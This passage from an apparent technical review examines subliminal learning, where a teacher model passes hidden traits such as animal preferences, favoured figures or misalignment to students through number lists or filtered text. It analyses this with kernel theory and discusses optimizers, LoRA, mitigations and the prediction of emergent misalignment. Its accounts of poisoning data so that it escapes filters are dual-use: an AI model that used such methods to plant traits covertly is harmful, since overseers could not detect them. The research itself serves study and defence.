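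The gap also appears between larger chat models. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but a smaller experiment with two runs per student gave similar results. Qwen and Llama split numbers into tokens differently, so weak transfer does not seem to require a shared tokenizer.

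A weak result may also be due to how the student was trained. Hu and colleagues turned failed transfer into successful transfer by changing the training method, so failure with one method is poor evidence that a trait cannot transfer between two models at all.

### Can another model read the number frequencies?

An unrelated student should pick up a signal more easily if it consists only of how often each number occurs than if it depends on exact positions. To test how much such frequencies can carry, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then built artificial lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. No number in the new lists depended on the request or on the numbers before it.

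The artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling numbers across a dataset removed most of the effect in a chat model, so the importance of order seems to depend on the model. But Tang and colleagues ran this test with teachers and students from the same model, so we don't yet know whether frequencies also carry the effect between different models.

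### Full probabilities make transfer easier

Tang and colleagues also tried soft imitation, in which the student continued passages of ordinary text and the teacher supplied its full probabilities for every next token. The teachers had learned their preference for an animal from synthetic documents that mentioned in passing how popular it was. The researchers removed passages that named the animal.

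Every Pythia student of the same size gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, and students whose teacher was built from their own model had no consistent advantage. In a wider test with models of different sizes and families, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher had a stronger effect than one built from the student's own model.

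These results are weaker evidence against the need for a shared start than they seem, because the full probabilities include those of animal names. A teacher that favours bears gives "bear" a higher probability in many contexts, even if the word never appears in the text, and the student can copy this directly. To test how much this matters, Tang and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, with and without 43 tokens that name animals. Leaving out the names greatly reduced transfer within Pythia-160M and removed almost all of it from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

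Much of the transfer between different models in this setting may therefore be open imitation of the trait. The test does not rule out hidden transfer through the thousands of less likely tokens, which this version of the training ignored. But a student trained on sampled numbers can't directly see the probability of "bear", so we can infer little about number lists from the success of soft imitation.

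### Good teachers and good students

Transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction than the other. When students trained on the teacher's full probabilities, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. When students trained on number lists, one retrained Pythia model strongly affected two others but was hardly affected by either.

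The kernel view allows for this. Suppose each model has one output, $x$ is a question about animals and $x'$ a request for numbers. The teacher trains until its answer to $x$ rises by 1, and the student trains until it matches the resulting change on $x'$. In the linearized model, the student's answer to $x$ then changes by

$$\frac{K_S(x,x')}{K_S(x',x')}\times\frac{K_T(x',x)}{K_T(x,x)}$$

where $K_S$ and $K_T$ are the kernels of student and teacher. The first factor depends only on the student and the second only on the teacher. Let both models have a kernel of 0.1 between the two inputs and a kernel of 1 for each input with itself, except that model B has 0.25 for the number request with itself. Transfer from A to B is 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04. From B to A it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

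Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they paired teachers and students from 13 stages of the same model's pretraining. They fitted one number for each stage as a teacher and another for each stage as a student. The product of the two numbers, corrected for how close the stages were, explained 90% to 97% of the variation in pairs left out of the fit. This match with the kernel formula is only suggestive, because the formula need not reduce to such a product when there are many training inputs, and other mechanisms could also produce one.

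The same experiments show that a shared start does not guarantee a visible effect. When teacher and student both started from the same weights, taken from early in pretraining, the teacher learned its preference almost perfectly, but the student acquired little of it from the number lists. Transfer rose sharply with weights from later in pretraining, at a point that varied between models. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not fix the size of the change.

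### Ordinary text: a hidden signal or faint meaning?

Preferences cross between model families much more easily when the teacher writes ordinary text. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, prompted a teacher to favour a person, country or religion and had it answer everyday instructions. They removed answers that referred to the subject and trained other models on the rest. With Gemma-3 as the teacher, three students named the favoured subject this often:

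| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Students trained on answers from an unprompted teacher never named either. The newer Gemma model showed the weakest effect for Reagan, so belonging to the teacher's model family doesn't seem to be what matters.

One explanation is that the answers still contain faint traces of meaning that any model could pick up. A reader commenting on *subliminal learning across models*, an early post on this kind of transfer, wanted to call it "subtle generalization" and reserve the term "subliminal learning" for effects that do not cross between models. Feng and colleagues report that two later analyses, by Conmy and by Casademunt and colleagues, also attribute the effect to such traces.

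Feng and colleagues found some evidence for this in the Catholicism data. About one answer in 200 contained a word associated with the religion, such as "grace" or "reverence". A second judge model rejected about half of a sample of these answers, compared with 2% of the others. When they generated new data and filtered it with the second judge, students at LoRA rank 1 named Catholicism about half as often. Visible traces therefore seem to account for a good part of the effect, though the experiment was run only once. The rest could come from meaning that both judges missed or from a signal without meaning. The follow-up post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* leaves the mechanism open.

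The kernel view can explain why the results differ from those with number lists. Models trained on human writing all learn that "reverence" is related to religion, so training any of them on one is likely to shift the other in the same direction. Any link between 087 and owls is probably an accident of one model's training. Over thousands of examples, the effects of even a weak association can add up if teacher and student share it, but they tend to cancel out if the two models' associations are unrelated.

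In *Beyond Owls*, a learned skill did not transfer between models, although the teacher also wrote ordinary text. A Nemotron student trained on answers from a Qwen teacher that could count letters got 9.5% of counting questions right, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised the student's score to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill. Answers to everyday instructions can hint at an author's attitudes, but it is hard to see how they would reveal a method for counting letters. The test covered only one pair of models and one skill, which is too little evidence for a general rule.

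Preference pairs selected with a prompt can also change models unrelated to the one that scored them, presumably because the prompt shifts both models toward roughly the same answers. Researchers could check this explanation before training by rescoring the selected pairs with the student.

### What has to match

The requirements depend on what the student sees.

| Training data | What teacher and student need in common |
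|---|---|
| Auxiliary outputs of a digit classifier | A compatible class layer, and either the hidden layers' start or the auxiliary layer |
| Sampled number lists | Nothing yet identified for weak transfer; usually the same pretrained weights for strong transfer |
| Full probabilities | Enough tokens in common for the student to copy the teacher's probabilities |
| Ordinary text | Probably similar associations between words and ideas |
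| Selected preference pairs | Probably a similar response to the prompt that selected them |

The question is least settled for students trained on sampled numbers, because existing pairs of models differ in several ways. A better experiment would pretrain pairs of small language models with the same architecture and tokenizer. The first group of pairs would share only these. The second would also share an output layer, frozen throughout training, but the other layers would start from different random weights and be trained on different text. The third would share all their pretrained weights.

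Researchers would fine-tune the teachers to have certain traits and then have them generate lists of numbers. All students would train only on the sampled digits. Controls would use lists generated by each teacher before fine-tuning. Researchers would choose the learning rate and number of steps using one set of traits and measure transfer on another, so that they would not mistake a few chance successes from trying many settings for transfer.

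If an identical output layer gave nearly as much transfer as identical weights, Brockers and colleagues' explanation would extend to language models. If it gave no more transfer than a common tokenizer, the other layers would have to matter. Researchers could also test whether transfer depends on agreement between the teacher's and student's kernels. They could measure how training on the lists affects each model's answers to the animal question, then check whether the pairs whose kernels agree most also show the most transfer.

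## Does the linear account survive long training and real optimizers?

The one-step theorem covers a single small step of plain gradient descent. Students trained on number lists usually take hundreds of steps with Adam, often through LoRA. The guarantee can then fail because the gradients change too much during training, or because the optimizer turns the gradient into a step the proof does not cover. Several groups have tested how much these training choices matter in language models, and their results conflict.

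### When fine-tuning stays nearly linear

Malladi and colleagues applied the kernel view to fine-tuning language models, after other researchers had applied it to image classifiers. They used models that fill in a missing word and tested them on 14 language tasks. To classify a film review, for example, one can add "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's logits for "great" and "terrible". Kernel regression using the gradients at the starting weights performed well with a suitable prompt of this kind, but poorly without one. With such a prompt, it often described the course of fine-tuning too.

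Their explanation is that a good prompt turns the task into something the model can nearly do already. The error in its outputs is then small, so a small change in the weights is enough to correct it. Their proof requires this error to shrink to zero as the model gets wider.

Soft imitation of a nearby teacher fits this condition well, because the error $p_S - p_T$ is small from the start. Training on sampled numbers doesn't fit it well, because the error on each token, $p_S - e_a$, stays large when no model, however wide, can predict a random digit with certainty. These errors mostly cancel over many different lists, but a student that sees the same lists repeatedly can start to memorize them. Feng and colleagues found that students could reproduce their training lists after a few passes through 10,000 examples. Memorizing random digits takes large changes in the logits, so the linear approximation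 is less reliable when students memorize their lists.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, derived a bound on the error of the approximation. They train with squared error and add a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ that pulls the weights back toward the start. Let $E_0$ be the model's initial error on the training data, $\ell$ a limit on how fast its outputs change with the weights, and $t$ the training time (the number of steps times the learning rate). Then

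$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\| \le 2\,\ell E_0\,\frac{1-e^{-\mu t}}{\mu}$$

Without the penalty, the right-hand side becomes $2\ell E_0 t$ and grows without limit. With it, the weights can never move farther than $2\ell E_0/\mu$. If $c$ limits how fast the gradients change, the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network $f_t$ and the linearized model $\bar f_t$ satisfies

$$\|f_t-\bar f_t\| \le 2\,\ell^2E_0\left(\frac{4cE_0}{\mu}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\mu t}}{\mu}\right)$$

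The curvature term, the one with $c$, is quadratic in $E_0$, so halving the initial difference between teacher and student divides it by four. This is another reason to expect imitation of a nearby teacher to be close to linear.

However, the bound is of limited use for long training. It keeps growing with $t$ even when the penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values, and it stays above zero even for a model with no curvature, where the linear approximation is exact. It also covers only the outputs on the training inputs, whereas researchers measure a trait on other inputs. A stronger penalty tightens the bound, but Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that too strong a penalty makes fine-tuning less effective.

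Another justification for the kernel view is that the tangent kernel of an ordinary network with random starting weights barely changes during training if the network is wide enough. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) argue in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* that this justification fails for attention, the operation that language models use to combine information from different tokens. "Linearized" here means that they replaced attention's softmax with a linear function, not that they made the model linear in its weights.

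Their network first mixes the training images with one another through this simplified attention, then passes them to a trainable two-layer network. The mixing cubes the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the image similarity matrix, and the required width they derive grows with the sixth power of the original ratio. For MNIST the ratio is about 1,000, so this factor alone is $10^{18}$, and the full requirement exceeds $10^{24}$ units. In their experiments, widening an ordinary network brought it closer to its infinite-width limit, but widening the network with attention did not.

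This is a good reason not to defend the linear account of language models by appealing to infinite width, but it does not show that fine-tuning is nonlinear. Minoza and colleagues studied networks that start from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from pretrained ones. A tangent kernel exists at the pretrained weights whatever the network's width, and it may change little during brief fine-tuning.

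### Many plain steps in a linear model

In a fully linear model, as the earlier derivation showed, the guarantee holds for any number of plain gradient steps on the whole dataset. It also holds if each step uses a different random batch. Let $G_b$ be the matrix $G$ computed on batch $b$. One step changes the remaining difference between teacher and student as follows:

$$D-\delta_{t+1} = (I-\eta G_b)(D-\delta_t)$$

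If the learning rate is small enough, multiplying by $I-\eta G_b$ never makes a vector longer. The student therefore never gets farther from the teacher than it was at the start, so $\|D-\delta_t\|\le\|D\|$. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

$$D^\top\delta_t \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta_t\|^2 \ge 0$$

Neither the order nor the number of batches matters. If the teacher took one plain gradient step on its own loss, the guarantee about that loss follows as in the one-step proof.

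This argument assumes soft targets. Sampled text adds noise that can push the student toward or away from the teacher, though more data reduces the noise. If a student started from the same point as its teacher, trained on soft targets with small, plain gradient steps, and still moved away from the teacher, the cause would have to be curvature. With another optimizer, the student can move away even if the model has no curvature.

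### How Adam can turn the student away from the teacher

Suppose a model has two weights. The gradient of its output is (1, 2) on a question about animals and (3, −1) on a request for numbers. The inner product of these gradients is 1, so the tangent kernel between the two inputs is positive.

The teacher takes one gradient step to raise its animal output, which also changes its number output. The student then takes one step to imitate the change in the number output. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each gradient, so the table compares plain gradient steps with steps that use only signs. All learning rates are 1.

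| Optimizer | Teacher's weight change | Change in teacher's number output | Student's weight change | Change in student's animal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps for both | (1, 2) | +1 | (3, −1) | +1 |
| Plain for the teacher, signs for the student | (1, 2) | +1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Signs for both | (1, 1) | +2 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| The same fixed rescaling for both | (1/3, 2) | −1 | (−1, 1) | +1 |

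In the second row, the inner product of the two weight changes is 1 − 2 = −1, so the student's step points away from the teacher. The student still learns its training task, since its number output rises by 4, but its answer about animals moves away from the teacher's.

Using signs for both models does not restore the guarantee. Malladi and colleagues derived the kernel for this kind of training:

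$$K_{\text{sign}}(x,x') = \nabla f(x)^\top \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla f(x')\right)$$

This kernel depends on which input the model trains on, unlike the ordinary tangent kernel. In the example, training on animals raises the number output by 2, but training on numbers lowers the animal output by 1. In the original proof, a negative sign cancels because the same kernel applies twice. Here the two kernels have opposite signs, so the negative sign does not cancel.

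The sign kernel describes only the early part of training with Adam, because later steps depend on all the earlier gradients. Malladi and colleagues cite a result that no kernel describes such training in general when batches are large.

The last row of the table shows what would bring the guarantee back. Both models multiply the first weight's step by 1/3 and leave the second weight's step alone. The teacher's number output now falls, and when the student imitates the fall, its animal output rises. To see why this works in general, let $S$ be a diagonal matrix of fixed positive scales, one for each weight. The teacher's step is $D=-\varepsilon S\nabla L_T$ and the student's is $\delta=\eta SGD$. To first order, the teacher's loss changes in the student by

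$$\nabla L_T^\top\delta = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}D^\top S^{-1}\,\eta\,SGD = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}D^\top GD \le 0$$

When both models use the same fixed rescaling, the scales cancel. Such a rescaling is equivalent to plain gradient descent with each weight measured in different units, and the theorem holds in any units the two models share. This restores only the guarantee about the teacher's loss, because the inner product $D^\top\delta$ in the original units can still be negative.

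Real training with Adam does not meet this condition. Each model's scales depend on its own gradients, so they differ between a teacher and student trained on different data, and they keep changing during training. A prompted teacher has no optimizer, and therefore no such scales.

An experiment by Blank and colleagues suggests that Adam's effectiveness does not come from its changing scales. They trained a Qwen student with Adam for one pass, then kept the resulting scale for each weight fixed in a new run with SGD. In a cruder version, they did not train the tenth of the LoRA weights with the smallest scales, which have the largest gradients, and gave all the others one common scale. The student still acquired the trait, although this version amounts to plain SGD on 90% of the weights.

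In Blank and colleagues' experiments, plain steps seem to fail because a few weights with very large gradients dominate the updates. They say they have no principled explanation for why this should matter so much, but one follows from the recovery formula for the linearized model. Training becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $G$. Suppose that eigenvalue is 100, and a direction important for the trait has an eigenvalue of 0.01. The learning rate then has to stay below 0.02, and after 450 steps the student has recovered at most 9% of the teacher's change in that direction. If freezing a few weights reduces the largest eigenvalue to 1, the learning rate can be a hundred times higher, and the student can recover nearly all of that change in the same number of steps.

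### Why the experiments on language models disagree

Four groups have tested whether subliminal learning needs Adam or LoRA.

| Study | Teacher | Number lists | Plain SGD with LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Prompted | 10,000 | No transfer | No transfer |
| Nief and colleagues | Prompted | 10,000 | About as much as with Adam | No transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steered with a trained vector | 10,000 | Transfer | Transfer |
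| Feng and colleagues | Prompted | 10,000 to 500,000 | Transfer with 100,000 lists but not with 10,000 | Strong transfer with 500,000 lists |

Blank and colleagues obtained their negative results in Qwen, Llama and OLMo. Their SGD students reached a similarly low training loss. But most of the loss on random digits is unrelated to the trait, so a student can lower the loss considerably without learning the small differences that the teacher's prompt makes.

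The learning rate probably explains part of the disagreement about SGD. Morgulis and Hewitt needed a rate of 0.3 for Qwen, 1,500 times the rate they used with Adam, and found it only after a search. They also steered their teacher with a vector, which leaves a stronger signal in the lists than a prompt does. Neither point explains how Nief and colleagues succeeded with a prompted teacher and 10,000 lists. Blank and colleagues report that they could not reproduce a concurrent SGD result even with the same settings, so the disagreement is unresolved.

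The disagreement about rank is easier to resolve. Nief and colleagues trained students at many LoRA ranks, all with the same learning rate, and found that transfer first rose with rank and then fell. Students named the cat in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256, compared with 9.5% for the original model. They called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA because of this pattern and the failure of full fine-tuning.

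Feng and colleagues reproduced this pattern with the same learning rate, but the rise at low ranks disappeared when they tuned the rate separately for each rank. For all four animals they tested, transfer was then strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased to 256.

The linear account explains why low-rank students learn more slowly when all ranks share a learning rate. Both groups set $\alpha$ equal to $r$, so the factor $\alpha/r$ in the LoRA formula is always 1. Each extra unit of rank then adds trainable weights that act on the same outputs, so the first step changes those outputs roughly in proportion to the rank. A rank-1 student therefore needs a learning rate about eight times that of a rank-8 student to make the same initial progress.

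The amount of data explains most of the remaining difference. With 10,000 lists, Feng and colleagues saw hardly any transfer at rank 32 or above, even with tuned learning rates. With 500,000, the preference transferred strongly at every rank they tried and under full fine-tuning. These results show that transfer requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer. But they may overstate how much transfer to expect in ordinary use, because the researchers excluded learning rates that made the student's writing incoherent, then chose from the rest those that made it express the trait most strongly.

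More data also means more training steps, so to separate the two effects, they trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists. The preference for cats kept rising slowly, but at the higher ranks it never reached the level that 25,800 different lists produced in two passes. In a similar test with SGD, a rank-8 student acquired the preference from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times, although both runs took 4,500 steps. With Adam, the student acquired it even from the repeated lists.

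A linear model would also benefit more from new lists than from repeated ones. Unlike repeated lists, new lists average out the sampling noise, as Chen and colleagues found for steering vectors, and move more of the change into the direction that all inputs share.

### What low rank adds

The effect that rank has once the learning rates are tuned is harder to explain with the linear account. LoRA normally starts with $B$ at zero and random values in $A$. While $B$ is zero, changing $A$ doesn't affect the output, so the linearized version of LoRA trains only $B$. Averaged over the random values of $A$, its tangent kernel is a multiple of the kernel for full fine-tuning of the same matrices, and the random deviations from this average shrink as the rank grows. Malladi and colleagues use this kernel argument to explain why LoRA can work about as well as full fine-tuning.

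By this reasoning, LoRA at rank 256 should behave much like full fine-tuning, and it does. LoRA at rank 1 should behave like a noisier version of full fine-tuning, but Feng and colleagues found that it had a large advantage in transferring a trait with 25,800 lists.

The linearized model must therefore leave out something that matters. One candidate is that $A$ also changes during training, which makes $BA$ nonlinear in the trained weights and lets the student adjust which input features it responds to. Another is Adam's rescaling of the steps for $A$ and $B$. Researchers could separate the two by freezing $A$ at its random starting values. If rank 1 then lost its advantage, changes in $A$ would be the likely cause.

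Low-rank training tends to concentrate the trait in one component of the learned matrix $BA$. Nief and colleagues split $BA$ into rank-1 components and kept only the largest. When $BA$ had a rank below 64, that component alone recovered most of the preference.

The digit classifier shows a milder version of the same pattern. When Feng and colleagues trained its students with LoRA, transfer increased with rank, peaked between ranks 8 and 64, and then weakened. Ordinary training on labelled digits stopped improving at ranks 8 to 16. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student needs enough rank to represent the trait, and that more rank than that makes it easier to fit the data in some other way. A complex skill could need more rank than a favourite animal, which may need very little.

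### Keeping the student's outputs close to the start

If transfer required the student to move far from its starting point, holding it close should prevent the transfer. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested this idea with liminal training, which penalizes the student for departing from the original model's probabilities on the training text:

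$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \beta(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})$$

The weight $\beta$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The method was tested on five models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, using number lists and, separately, written solutions to school mathematics problems. The outcome measure was the probability of the teacher's animal, averaged over checkpoints throughout training.

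| | Ordinary training | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the animal's probability, number lists | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Rise in the animal's probability, mathematics solutions | 3.32 points | 0.85 points |
| Gain in mathematics accuracy | 23.0 points | 22.2 points |

The student kept nearly all of the useful skill and lost most of the unwanted preference, although Llama's gain in mathematics was about 7 points smaller. Stopping training early did not prevent the transfer.

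The same method had a much smaller effect in the digit classifier. Kitkana and Arora applied the penalty to the three auxiliary outputs, keeping it at full strength for the first of five training passes and then gradually reducing it to zero. Average accuracy on digits fell only from 55.3% to 49.0%. The student's loss on digits fell more slowly at first, then faster as the penalty faded.

A linear model predicts this kind of delay. The penalty and the imitation loss act on the same outputs, so while $\beta$ is constant the student converges toward $PD/(1+\beta)$ instead of $PD$, which is halfway if $\beta=1$ and the losses are equally strong. Once the penalty fades, the student moves toward $PD$ again. Solving the linear equations for either schedule shows that, by the end of training, the student has recovered at most about a fifth less of the teacher's change in any direction than it would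 have without the penalty.

The reduction in the language models is much larger than that, but it isn't necessarily evidence against linearity. Yanagisawa and colleagues averaged over all of training, including the period when the penalty was strongest. Their penalty may also have been stronger relative to the loss on the text. And a moderate change in a logit can change a probability a lot. If an animal's probability starts at 1%, adding 4 to its logit raises the probability to 36%, while adding 2.5 raises it to only 11%.

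Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with a linear model. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics solutions written in French, then asked it questions in English. With ordinary training, it answered in French over 90% of the time within 100 steps. In one variant, they applied the penalty only during the first of three passes, then trained without it for the remaining 128 or so steps. The model still answered in French only 7.3% of the time on average, close to the original model's 5.5%, while its mathematics accuracy nearly doubled to 56.4%.

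Once the penalty ended, a linear student trained with plain gradient descent would have headed back toward the same final weights. This student did not, which suggests that its early steps determined which solution it found, through either curvature or Adam. But French was visible in the training data, so the experiment may not show how hidden traits behave. It also covered only one model and one trait.

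### Penalties on the weights can strengthen transfer

Feng and colleagues found that regularization, meaning any constraint that favours simpler or smaller changes, can strengthen subliminal learning, though they had expected it to limit the effect. At rank 256, students trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired the preference for cats. With a penalty on the LoRA weights, they acquired it about as strongly as rank-8 students without one, or more strongly. One version of the penalty shrank all the LoRA weights by a small percentage after each step, and the other shrank them by a fixed amount, which set small weights to exactly zero.

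They saw something similar with preference pairs selected by the log-linear method. The usual training method for such pairs has a setting that controls how closely the student stays to the original model, and setting it to keep the student closer produced more transfer.

A linear model with a penalty on the distance from the starting weights would not lead us to expect this. In a direction that $G$ stretches by $\lambda$, a penalty of strength $\mu$ cuts the share of the teacher's change that the student finally recovers from 1 to

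$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}$$

With $\mu=0.1$, the student recovers 91% of the teacher's change in a direction where $\lambda$ is 1 and 9% where $\lambda$ is 0.01. The penalty also suppresses sampling noise, so the student's total change may point more accurately toward the teacher's. But the change is smaller, and a student generally needs a larger one to name the cat more often. The penalty could strengthen the preference for the cat only if it happened to remove components of the change that were weakening that preference.

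The explanation may be that the penalty applies to $A$ and $B$ rather than to distance. Many pairs of matrices have the same product $BA$, and the smallest total of squared entries among those pairs is twice the sum of the product's singular values, which measure the strength of its separate components. Shrinking $A$ and $B$ therefore favours products with only a few strong components, so a penalized rank-256 student comes to resemble a low-rank one.

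Results with ordinary text are consistent with this. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma on answers from a teacher with a hidden preference for Catholicism. Penalties on the LoRA weights raised transfer in a rank-256 student to about the level of a rank-8 student. The same penalties increased transfer only slightly in full fine-tuning, where they acted directly on the distance from the pretrained weights. In this case, a low-rank change seems to have mattered more than a small one. Transfer does not require low rank, however, because the weight changes in fully fine-tuned students that learned the cat preference from many lists did not appear to be low-rank.

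## Can gradient overlap predict which behaviours will move?

If the linear account is right, researchers should be able to use it to predict the side effects of training as well as explain them afterward. They can compute gradients before training starts and use them to measure how much the training data overlaps with each behaviour. From that overlap, they can predict which behaviours will change and how far, then train the model and check.

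In emergent misalignment there is no teacher with a shared start, so the theorem guarantees nothing and any forecast has to come from measuring the gradients. If $L$ is the loss on the narrow data and $M$ measures some behaviour, one small step of gradient descent changes the behaviour by

$$\Delta M \approx -\eta\,\nabla M(\theta_0)^\top\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

The result can have either sign, because the kernel applies only once.

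### An overlap score for digit classifiers

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl proposes a score called coverage for students that share their teacher's start. It is the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's weight change $D$ in the hidden layers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{D^\top G D}{\|D\|\,\|GD\|}$$

The numerator is the amount of transfer the theorem gives for one step. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the direction. Suppose $D$ is (1, 1). If $G$ stretches both directions by 1, the amount is 2 and the coverage is 1. If $G$ stretches the first direction by 100 and the second by 1, the amount rises to 101, but the coverage falls to 0.71 because nearly all of the step goes along the first direction.

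Madl computed coverage for 54 kinds of random noise, then trained a digit classifier's student on each kind. Coverage had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's accuracy on digits. The unscaled amount $D^\top GD$ (−0.10) and how well the student learned to match the auxiliary outputs (−0.13) had almost no correlation with accuracy. Coverage likely predicts better because the student takes many steps, so the size of its first gradient matters less than whether training also reaches the weaker directions.

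Madl also used coverage to predict students' accuracy on five new kinds of noise before training any students on them. The predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. For noise that varies sharply from pixel to pixel, the predicted accuracy was 81.5% and the students reached 82.5%, although Madl had expected this noise to transfer little because digits are smooth shapes. In another experiment, Madl mixed two kinds of noise at constant strength to raise coverage from 0.012 to 0.042, and accuracy rose from 12% to 54%.

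When teachers started from different weights than their students, the overlap was zero or negative and the students scored at chance, as predicted. This correct prediction is weaker evidence than the others, because a mismatched class layer alone is enough to lower average accuracy to 10%.

### Where the score fails in language models

The prediction about different starting weights failed in pretrained language models. Madl fine-tuned a small Pythia model, the teacher, to give one token, such as "seven", a high probability. Madl then trained a student with different starting weights to match the teacher's full probabilities on random text, leaving "seven" out of the loss. The student's probability of writing "seven" on neutral prompts still rose from below 0.0001 to about 0.5.

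Coverage wrongly predicted much weaker transfer to a separately trained sibling of the teacher's original model. It was 0.29 for a student that started from the original model and 0.07 for one that started from the sibling. But the sibling acquired the preference at least as strongly as the original model in all eight combinations of teacher strength and training method. So did a larger model that another group had pretrained independently.

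In this experiment the preference passes through tokens with similar output vectors, such as "eight" and "nine", and different models tend to learn similar neighbours for a given word. When Madl removed the overlap between the output vector of "seven" and those of its neighbours, the transfer disappeared. The failure shows that low coverage does not guarantee safety, but it does not contradict the theorem, which applies only when teacher and student share a start. The student also saw full probabilities for words closely related to the hidden one, which can carry more information about the preference than a list of sampled digits.

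Even with a shared starting point, coverage did not reliably predict transfer. Madl tested 50 tokens in each of two models. In Pythia-1B, a token that transferred strongly had higher coverage than one that did not in 94% of comparisons. In a small Qwen model the figure was 49%, which is no better than guessing.

Coverage did better at identifying which trait would transfer. Madl compared each student's first step with the teachers' weight changes for six traits, and each step was closest to the weight change for the trait that the student went on to acquire. Gradient overlap may therefore help us rank the possible effects of one dataset even if it cannot predict their size.

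### A transfer matrix for thirty colours

Zhao and Zhong tested such rankings on a larger scale. They trained one student for each of 30 favourite colours, using number lists from a teacher with that colour in its prompt, and then measured every student's change on all 30 colours. The results form a trait-transfer matrix:

$$\mathrm{SL}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}\right]$$

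Here $z$ is the teacher's colour, $z'$ is a possible answer, and $q$ is a question about favourite colours. An entry of 0.7 means the answer became about twice as likely.

The matrix has clear clusters. After Zhao and Zhong subtracted the average for each teacher and each answer, colours in the same hue family gained more from one another than from the rest. The same held for families of cities and animals in all 30 combinations of model, trait family and training data. Some other trait usually gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56.4% of cases a trait from the teacher's own group did.

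The linear account allows for this. Suppose each colour prompt acts like a small weight change $D_z$, which also points along the gradient of that colour's log-probability. To first order, a student of the colour-$z$ teacher then gains on colour $z'$ in proportion to $D_{z'}^\top G D_z$. If $G$ is the identity, with $D_{\text{emerald}} = (1, 0)$ and $D_{\text{green}} = (2, 1)$, a student of the emerald teacher gains twice as much on green as on emerald. The theorem requires a gain on emerald, but that gain need not be the largest.

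We can estimate this product without computing gradients. On the number requests, $D_{z'}^\top G D_z$ is approximately the covariance between the two prompts' effects on the numbers' log-probabilities. One of Zhao and Zhong's measures is close to a scaled version of this covariance. For each pair of colours, they calculated the cosine between the shifts that the two prompts cause in the probabilities of the numbers 00 to 99, giving common numbers more weight.

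For colours and sampled numbers, this cosine correlated at 0.63 with the trait-transfer matrix. Across 12 settings with Qwen, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, so the measure accounted for 8% to 52% of the variation. The steering measure described earlier did better in every setting. The cosine is also the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why one colour raises a second more than the second raises the first.

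During training, the students first acquired a broad shift shared by similar traits and only later acquired more specific preferences. The recovery formula for the linearized model predicts this order if the shared directions have the largest eigenvalues.

### The first step of training on insecure code

For emergent misalignment, Nadaf measured gradient overlap in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The behaviour was a margin between two stored answers to an unrelated question $q$, a misaligned one $a^+$ and an aligned one $a^-$ of similar length:

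$$M(\theta) = \log p_\theta(a^+\mid q) - \log p_\theta(a^-\mid q)$$

A rise in $M$ means the model has moved toward the misaligned answer. This margin has a gradient, unlike a judge's verdict. Nadaf used 195 such pairs of answers, in 75 groups of questions.

For each dataset, Nadaf used the sign kernel from the previous section to predict how Adam's first step, $u = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(\theta_0))$, would affect the margin. The predicted effect is $\nabla M(\theta_0)^\top u$.

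The first step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the same code framed as material for a security course. The difference was positive in 69% of the 75 question groups and is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it was small, about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. The two steps were otherwise nearly the same, and their effects across the groups had a correlation of 0.99.

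Comparisons with other data support the theory less. Averaged over the question groups, the cosine between the first step and the margin's gradient was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for ordinary, harmless chat. The table's figures differ slightly because they are averages over all 195 pairs of answers.

| Data for the first step | Cosine with the misalignment margin |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
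| The same code, framed as teaching | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code, no longer matched to its requests | 0.0317 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

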